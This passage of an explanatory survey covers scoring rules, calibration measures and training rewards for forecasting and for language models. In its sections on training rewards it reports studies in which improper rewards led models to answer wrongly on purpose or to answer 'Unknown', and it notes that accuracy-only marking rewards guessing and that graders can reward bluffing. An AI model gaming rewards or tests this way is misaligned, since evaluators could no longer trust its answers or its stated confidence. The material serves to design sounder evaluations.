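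The choice of scoring rule can change which system ranks higher. Suppose ten events all happen. System X gave 0.95 to nine of them and 0.001 to the tenth, while system Y gave 0.65 to all ten. X ranks higher under the Brier score, but Y ranks higher under the logarithmic score, which penalizes X's 0.001 forecast much more heavily.

| | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.1225 | X |
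| Log score (higher is better) | −0.74 | −0.43 | Y |
| Spherical score (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.88 | X |

A user who acts only above 80% would have missed one event by following X and all ten by following Y. A user who acts above 10% would have missed one event with X and none with Y. Under the Brier score, X gains more from users with high thresholds than it loses from those with low ones. Under the log score, X loses more than it gains, because that score gives so much weight to very low thresholds. About 70% of X's deficit to Y on the tenth event comes from users who act on chances below 10%. If X had given that event 3% instead of 0.1%, it would have beaten Y under the log score too.

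Scoring rules can also rank real forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinitely bad because it had given zero probability to an event that then happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that a perfect forecaster scores best under every proper rule in the long run, but that the rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Foster and Hart found that the Brier and spherical scores can rank two forecasters differently even when both are perfectly calibrated.

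### Which rule suits which use

The log score suits predictions of rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a thousand and none matters a great deal. If an accident has a 0.1% chance, reporting zero instead worsens the expected Brier score by only one millionth, but it makes the expected log score infinitely bad.

The log score is also the natural way to weigh evidence about which forecaster is better. In the example of Ana and Ben, the average gain of 0.226 per event is the difference between their expected log scores. Gamblers who reinvest their winnings have a similar reason to use the log score. MacKay shows that if such a gambler bets optimally, the difference between the gambler's log score and the bookmaker's equals the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's money grows.

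The Brier score is a better default when many people will use the forecasts for different purposes and nobody knows their thresholds. Its penalty for one forecast cannot exceed 1, so one absurd forecast or one wrongly resolved question cannot ruin a long record. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log score treats assigning zero probability to an extremely improbable event as "an unforgivable sin". The log score's penalty is too harsh for a general comparison of forecasters, though it may be about right for a safety engineer.

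The spherical score makes sense when most questions have probabilities near 50% and small differences there matter. If the evaluator knows what decision the forecasts will inform, a rule that weights the relevant thresholds is better than any of the three. MacKay describes one for earthquakes that treats a missed earthquake and a false alarm quite differently. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) observes that most people use one of a few familiar rules and that there is very little research on how to choose one.

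Forecasting platforms use different scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. Prophet Arena uses the Brier score by default but also calculates how much money someone would make by betting on a model's forecasts (Li, 2025, *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*). These two measures can also rank models differently. Suppose one model is much better at sports, where market prices are accurate, and another is slightly better at finance, where they are not. The first will have the better Brier score, but bets based on the second may earn more.

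An evaluator can sometimes avoid choosing among proper scoring rules by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. If one forecaster has the lower loss throughout, it scores better under all of them. In the solar flare comparison, forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean ones at every threshold, so the choice of rule did not affect their ranking.

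### How a proper score can stop rewarding honesty

Propriety depends on how the forecaster is rewarded for the score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and will earn a bonus for a Brier score below 0.05. An honest report scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so it can never win the bonus. A report of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, which gives the forecaster a 70% chance of the bonus. MacKay recommends making any reward proportional to the score.

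Prizes for first place cause the same problem. A forecaster in second place near the end of a tournament may need to gamble on extreme probabilities to catch up, while the leader has a reason to be cautious. When MacKay was leading a football tournament at the University of York, MacKay protected the lead by giving more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones for the last few games. These cautious probabilities almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been copying all along. Requiring all forecasts in advance prevents forecasters from reacting to the standings, but AI developers who care only about topping a leaderboard still have some reason to prefer a risky system to an honest one.

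Evaluators often report a skill score, a ratio that measures how much a forecaster improved on a simple reference forecast, as Bickel and colleagues did for American rain forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the benefit of dishonesty shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it is hardly a concern with millions of rain forecasts but could matter more in a small test.

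Evaluators who use the log score often set a floor on probabilities to avoid infinite penalties. Ye and colleagues point out that the score is then no longer exactly proper when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the floor is 0.1% and a system's actual estimate for one outcome is 0.05%. It can report zero for that outcome without lowering its score and move the 0.05% to another outcome, where it might raise the score. This distortion is tiny, but a floor of 5% would create a much larger one. Propriety also depends on the forecast not influencing the outcome.

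### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers can use a proper score to train a language model as well as to test it. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The standard version divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that this division can make the score improper, because the spread depends on the outcome being predicted.

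Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half of the model's forecasts are 80% and half are 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01. If it does not, they are 0.64 and 0.81, which are much further apart. Dividing by the spread therefore strengthens the training signal more when the event happens. Under the formula Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, training would push the model towards about 96% instead of 80%. When they trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, the division made its forecasts too extreme, which worsened both its Brier and log scores, though its top choice was right about as often.

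Turtel and colleagues left out the division when they compared five strictly proper rules as rewards. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions and tested it on another 965. The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores, plus two from a flexible family called beta scores. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The table also gives each model's discrimination and its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

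| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| No forecasting training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

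All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would easily explain. With only one training run per reward, the log and Brier rewards each produced the best model by their own measure. Training involves chance, however, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained models had Brier scores from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a range almost ten times the gap between the two rewards in the table. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained models (0.1651 versus 0.1662), and discrimination was equal.

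In the repeated runs, the models did differ in the kinds of errors they made. Turtel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the forecasts and estimated that the Brier-trained models picked up more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models had less random scatter. Averaging several forecasts reduces scatter, so a developer might prefer the Brier reward when planning to average forecasts and the log reward when using single ones. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one base model and one set of news questions.

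Different proper rewards unsurprisingly produce different models. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that strictly proper rules can lead to different fitted predictions when the data or the model is limited. For ordinary yes-or-no forecasting, these results give little reason to worry about choosing between the log and Brier rewards. Developers would learn more by training with several seeds and testing under the rule that fits the intended use. Beta(8,8) did worst on both scores and on calibration, perhaps because it puts little weight on low probabilities and most of the test questions resolved "no", but a single run with settings that nobody tuned for that reward cannot confirm that explanation.

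The choice of scoring rule matters more when a model both writes an answer and states its confidence in it. A proper score rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but it does not reward giving a good answer. A model that answers nonsense with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of its confidence. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it should choose the answer most likely to be right.

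Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks this arrangement. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores, whose penalties have a limit, avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. They tested the Brier version on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Trained this way, the model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37.

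## What does marking each answer right or wrong reward?

Most tests of language models don't require a probability. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", and report the average as the model's accuracy. Under this rule, guessing never scores worse on average than answering "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options earns 0.25 points on average. Guessing somebody's birthday at random earns only 1/365 of a point on average, but that is still more than abstaining earns.

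Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, to two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, which inevitably produces errors about facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers optimise their models for benchmarks, and most benchmarks favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that answer below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

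*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got 43% right and o4-mini got 21%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

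This comparison shows that accuracy can rank models badly, but not that benchmarks cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit that claim well, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most of these questions and the popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) broadly supports the argument but adds that it is stronger for multiple choice than for open answers. A blind guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right, but a guess at an open question is worth something only if the model has some relevant knowledge.

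Better models will not entirely remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no answer that a model could find, however capable it is. On those questions, scoring by accuracy still gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

### Announcing a penalty for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. If an error costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence target t should therefore set the penalty at

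L = t/(1 − t).

A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 3, answering at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence the expected score is −0.6, so the model should abstain. A target of zero removes the penalty, which is the same as ordinary marking.

Exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Test designers have also used such penalties for language models, but usually without stating them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that a hidden penalty forces a trade-off, because a model that often declines to answer will do better under a large penalty, and one that guesses more will do better under a small one. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust to it and do best whatever its size.

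They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models that were then near the frontier. They also tried a simple check to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
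| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Stating the rule also improved all four models, even without the check, and Grok 4 improved the most.

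Stating the rule was not enough when wrong answers carried larger penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. To respond sensibly to a penalty, a model also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence target. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore hides its scoring rule from the products it tests, which look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a target of 80%. Buyers need to know how cautious a product is as sold, and a hidden penalty measures this. Stating the penalty is more useful to a company that will write its own prompts, because it tests whether the model can change its behaviour on request. *I-CALM* (2026) uses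 that ability by putting payoffs in the prompt to encourage abstention without retraining the model.

### A confidence target or a full probability?

With a single target, users learn from an answer only that the model's estimated chance of being right was above t. A stated probability is more informative because each user can compare it with their own threshold. But it isn't always more convenient than a less specific answer or none at all. A model that is unsure of a date can say "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", and a birthday guess with a stated probability of 1/365 is of little use. Some users also ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding the answer may be safer for them.

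The two approaches are closely related mathematically. Imagine a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. As with the penalty, answering pays only above t. Now suppose the model states its confidence c once, the examiner draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the answer counts only if c is above t. Averaged over all values of t, the model earns

- c + (1 − c²)/2 if its answer is right
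- (1 − c²)/2 if its answer is wrong.

Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues trained their model with exactly this reward, which is correctness minus the Brier score. Their reward therefore amounts to testing the model at every confidence target at once.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If an evaluator averages the penalty rule over all targets, with positive weight on each, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

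### Training on correctness and confidence together

Training experiments give more direct evidence than benchmark surveys about how right-or-wrong marking affects a model. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

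They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions. Training on correctness alone barely changed accuracy there (53.9%, against 53.3% for the untrained model), but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. With the Brier term, accuracy was 56.2% and calibration error was 0.21, which is still a large gap for anyone relying on the stated confidence. The rise in calibration error after training on correctness alone was modest, but it supports the view that rewarding only correctness encourages overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. On questions like those used in training, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with the same reward as accuracy improved.

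A second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, gave a similar result. Adding the Brier term barely changed accuracy on mathematics (72.7% with it, 72.9% without) and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and reduced calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25.

The reward seems to affect calibration more than the prompt does. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without that reasoning and 0.03 with it. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

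One weakness of the combined reward is that right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this overlap may make training sensitive to the choice of data. A model that reports its true chance of being right, p, earns p² on average. Raising that chance from 0% to 10% therefore adds only 0.01 to its average reward, compared with 0.1 under plain correctness. Giving the Brier term one third of its usual weight, one of the fixes the paper tries, raises the gain to 0.07.

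Too much weight on confidence causes a worse problem. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model's expected score is p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gains by answering wrongly on purpose, as it can under the log score. Tan and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three small models. The table shows how accurately one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, answered questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed.

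| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model lost proportionally more of its accuracy on harder questions under the faulty rewards, as the theory predicts. Some models trained this way answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but eliminated nearly every correct answer on another, and Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A reward that is sound according to their theory can also give poor results. A model trained with one scored only 33% on the easy problems in the second set, compared with 53% for a model trained on correctness alone. Developers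 should therefore check accuracy separately whenever they reward calibration.

### Have benchmarks changed their marking?

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that scores a wrong answer below an abstention. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In effect, an error loses 1 point and the confidence target is 50%. Kalai and colleagues also cite a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses the same penalty.

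Artificial Analysis includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a ranking of models that combines several benchmarks, so the change has spread beyond specialist tests of hallucination to a general leaderboard. The test is still a small part of the index. Although it is designed to discourage guessing, version 5.0 of the index gives its accuracy figure a weight of 10% and its figure for avoiding hallucinations only 5%, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka.

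### Where right-or-wrong marking works well

Marking answers right or wrong works for any system that gives answers, even one that can't state a probability, and it does little harm when guesses almost never succeed. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and converted the answers into numbers that are hard to guess. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. We can learn a great deal about the system from a score that high, even without stated probabilities, and a better rule for abstaining could have changed the result on only one problem.

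Checking individual answers also shows what mistake a system made, which an average score cannot show. On one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker systems copied a paper's formulas, which were valid only in five dimensions. A physicist about to use that result needs to know about the error, however good the system's record is. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. A marking scheme that treated every refusal as an honest abstention would have missed both mistakes.

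Some questions are so basic that a system should get them right every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. A model that gave the right count 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but still not good enough. For such questions, the evaluator should count errors, preferably over repeated attempts.

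Common ways of reporting repeated attempts can hide how often a system fails. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each of 54 advanced problems from the CritPt benchmark. It was right in 87.5% of attempts and solved 94.4% of the problems at least once. For someone who needs the right answer every time, the more relevant figure is the share of problems it solved on all four attempts, which these results imply was between 67% and 85% (36 to 46 problems).

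### When the answer key is wrong

Marks are reliable only if the answer key is correct. Chandra and colleagues first thought GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists audited six benchmarks. In the three that drew on existing exercises and exams, the auditors examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol. Only four were real mistakes, and the rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

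The corrected scores are much higher, but some of the increases are hard to interpret. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The auditors had reviewed only questions that the model missed on every attempt, so they could not catch a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Dropping 86 questions that a model always misses would by itself raise its score from 47% to 82%. CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter physics problems, gives stronger evidence that flawed questions had lowered scores. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grading method before and after, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

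Penalties for wrong answers make mistakes in the answer key more harmful. When the key marks a correct answer wrong, the model loses 1 point under ordinary marking, 4 points with a confidence target of 75%, and 10 points with a target of 90%. If the key marks one in ten correct answers wrong, a model that is always right averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points at the 90% target, the same as if it had never answered. An evaluator should therefore check the key carefully before setting a high target.

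Errors in the answer key also distort training, because a model trained on marks learns to estimate its chance of being marked right, which may differ from its chance of being right. Language models often grade the answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which rewards bluffing. Evaluators who recheck only the answers marked wrong will find the grading errors that lowered the model's score but miss those that raised it, so they should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

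## How is calibration measured, and can it be achieved without knowledge?

Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A single forecast has no frequency, so an evaluator has to group similar forecasts and count how many of the events in each group happened. The result therefore depends partly on the grouping.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

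A reliability diagram plots this comparison. Each group of forecasts is one point, with the group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than the forecaster predicted. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) takes an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on pundits. Between 1985 and 2005, the optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Both points would be far below the diagonal. The Weather Channel's 70% forecasts, which were too low, would be above it.

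A good diagram also shows how many forecasts lie behind each point, since a point based on three forecasts can be far from the diagonal by chance. Turtel and colleagues added small histograms of these counts to their forecasting models' diagrams. The histograms showed that the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, which suited a set of questions that mostly resolved "no".

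Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator divides the probability scale into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the distance between forecast and frequency:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |o − p|, summed over the bins.

Here n is the number of forecasts in a bin, N is the total number of forecasts, o is the share of the bin's events that happened, and p is the bin's average stated probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance, and 40 of them happen, then gives another 50 events a 30% chance, and 10 of them happen. The gap between o and p is 0 in the first bin and 0.10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

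Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 62% chance and 34 of them happen, then gives another 50 events a 68% chance and 31 happen. The observed frequencies are 68% and 62%, the reverse of the forecasts. With bins ten points wide, all 100 forecasts fall in the 60–70% bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With bins five points wide, each group is off by six points and the ECE is 0.06. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, and Foster and Hart prove a similar result for the calibration measures associated with other proper scores.

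Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because they make luck look like error. In the extreme case, every forecast has its own bin. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance is then off by 0.3 if it happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't, for an average error of 0.42.

Chance affects the ECE even with ten bins. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 forecasts that fall evenly into ten bins, the ECE will be about 0.07 on average. With 1,000 forecasts, it will be about 0.03. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the log-trained model had an ECE of 0.043 on 965 questions, and the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.057. The log-trained model may therefore have been very nearly calibrated, and its lead may be largely due to chance.

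Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives 0.005 instead of 0.05 in the 100-question example. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, notes that the squared measure is at least the square of the absolute measure and at most the absolute measure itself, so if one shrinks to zero, the other does too. But a score of 0.01 is excellent on the absolute measure and only mediocre on the squared measure, where it corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

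### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The squared measure has the advantage of being one part of the Brier score. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three terms, which measure calibration error, discrimination and the uncertainty of the outcomes.

Take all the forecasts that state the same probability p, and let o be the share of those events that happened. The group's average Brier score is

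o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The algebra is the same as in the explanation of why the Brier score rewards honesty, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second measures how mixed the group's outcomes are, from 0 if they are all the same to 0.25 if half the events happened.

Now write b for the base rate across all the questions. The variance of all the outcomes is b(1 − b). Like any variance, it is the sum of the average variance inside the groups, which is the average of o(1 − o), and the variance between them, which is the average of (o − b)². Replacing the average of o(1 − o) accordingly gives

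Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each group counts in proportion to its number of forecasts. The middle term measures discrimination, by how far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate. Forecasters want it to be large, so it has a minus sign. In the 100-question example, 50 of the events happened, so the base rate is 0.5.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
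|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | ½ × (0.8 − 0.8)² + ½ × (0.3 − 0.2)² | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | ½ × (0.8 − 0.5)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.5)² | 0.09 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.165 |

Scoring the 100 forecasts one at a time gives the same total. Miscalibration barely affects this forecaster's score, since changing every 30% to 20% would improve it only from 0.165 to 0.16. The ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improves the score by 0.09.

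Someone who stated the base rate of 50% for every question would have a single group, in which p, o and b are all equal. Calibration error and discrimination would both be zero, leaving a Brier score of 0.25. Both would also be zero for someone who always stated any other base rate, like the forecaster who announced "22%" every day.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, is miscalibrated but has a score of 0.0625, far better than the one who always says 50%.

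Every proper score splits into the same three terms. If we count the log score as a loss, the 100 forecasts average 0.513, which is 0.013 for calibration error, minus 0.193 for discrimination, plus 0.693 for outcome uncertainty. The split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group have the same probability. If bins mix nearby probabilities, the three Brier terms only approximately add up to the Brier score.

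### Why every coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Stating the base rate requires knowing it, but a forecaster can learn it along the way. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a standard method. After r wet days out of n, the forecaster states a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain the next day, which is 50% on the first day and 33% after three wet days in ten. If the share of wet days approaches a fixed value, the forecasts approach the same value and become calibrated. But if rain tends to follow rain, an evaluator who looks only at days that follow a wet day will find that rain was more frequent than forecast.

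Dawid's main theorem is that coherent forecasters must expect their own forecasts to be calibrated. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, which prevents them from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a coherent forecaster makes a forecast every day and learns each outcome before making the next. An evaluator selects days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "days with a forecast near 70%" or "days after rain". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency on those days shrinking to zero.

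This is because a coherent forecaster expects each day's error to be zero on average, given everything known at the time; otherwise, the forecaster would have stated a different probability. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has variance at most ¼. The average error over n days then has standard deviation at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

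Dawid found this result troubling because it leaves a coherent forecaster unable to learn from a bad record. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and thinks the day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. The maximum is then above it on 80 of the first 100 days. The forecaster's own probabilities gave 80 or more such days less than one chance in a billion. But under those probabilities, the days are also like independent tosses of a fair coin, so naming a higher temperature tomorrow because of the record would be incoherent, even though it would be sensible.

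In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence requires very little. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent, though a few days' weather will probably prove them wrong. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem concerns an infinite series, and no finite record can show what happens in the limit.

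Dawid saw no dilemma for a statistical system such as a medical diagnosis program, because nobody assumes the program is infallible and its users can correct or replace it when its predictions are wrong. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, since an evaluator does not have to share a system's confidence in its own calibration.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued more generally in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that if every coherent forecaster is almost certain of being calibrated in the long run, this expectation is no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Kadane's believer in odd-numbered rain expects a perfect record just as a trained meteorologist does. We can distinguish the two by comparing their actual records, but only over a finite number of forecasts.

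### How short-run calibration scores reward hedging

Seidenfeld also argued that scoring calibration over a short run encourages forecasters to hedge. Suppose a forecaster knows that five independent events each have a 90% chance and that five others each have a 10% chance. Honest forecasts have an expected squared calibration error of 0.018, all of it due to luck. Forecasting 50% for all ten lowers the expected error to 0.009, because luck has less effect on the observed frequency in one group of ten than in two groups of five. However, the expected Brier score gets much worse, rising from 0.09 to 0.25.

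A forecaster who sees the outcomes of earlier forecasts has a second way to cheat. Suppose only 6 of the 10 events given 70% so far have happened, and the next event is almost certain. If the forecaster gives it 70% instead of 99%, the record for 70% forecasts will probably improve to 7 out of 11, or 64%. A calibration score is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and training a model to minimise it would reward the model for reporting probabilities that differ from its best estimates.

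### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treated forecasting as a game between a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and an opponent who controls it. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can win by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

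But the forecaster wins if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. Foster and Vohra proved that under these conditions the forecaster can make the calibration error as small as desired, whatever the weather does. According to Hart, several journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

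A simple procedure called forecast hedging shows how this works. The forecaster uses only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%, and keeps a record for each. Suppose 45 of the 100 days with a 40% forecast were wet, five more than predicted, and 45 of the 100 days with a 50% forecast were wet, five fewer than predicted. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow. The table shows how the gap of five days changes.

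| Tomorrow's weather | If the coin picks 40% | If the coin picks 50% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5 → 5.6 | 5 → 4.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | 5 → 4.6 | 5 → 5.5 | +0.05 |

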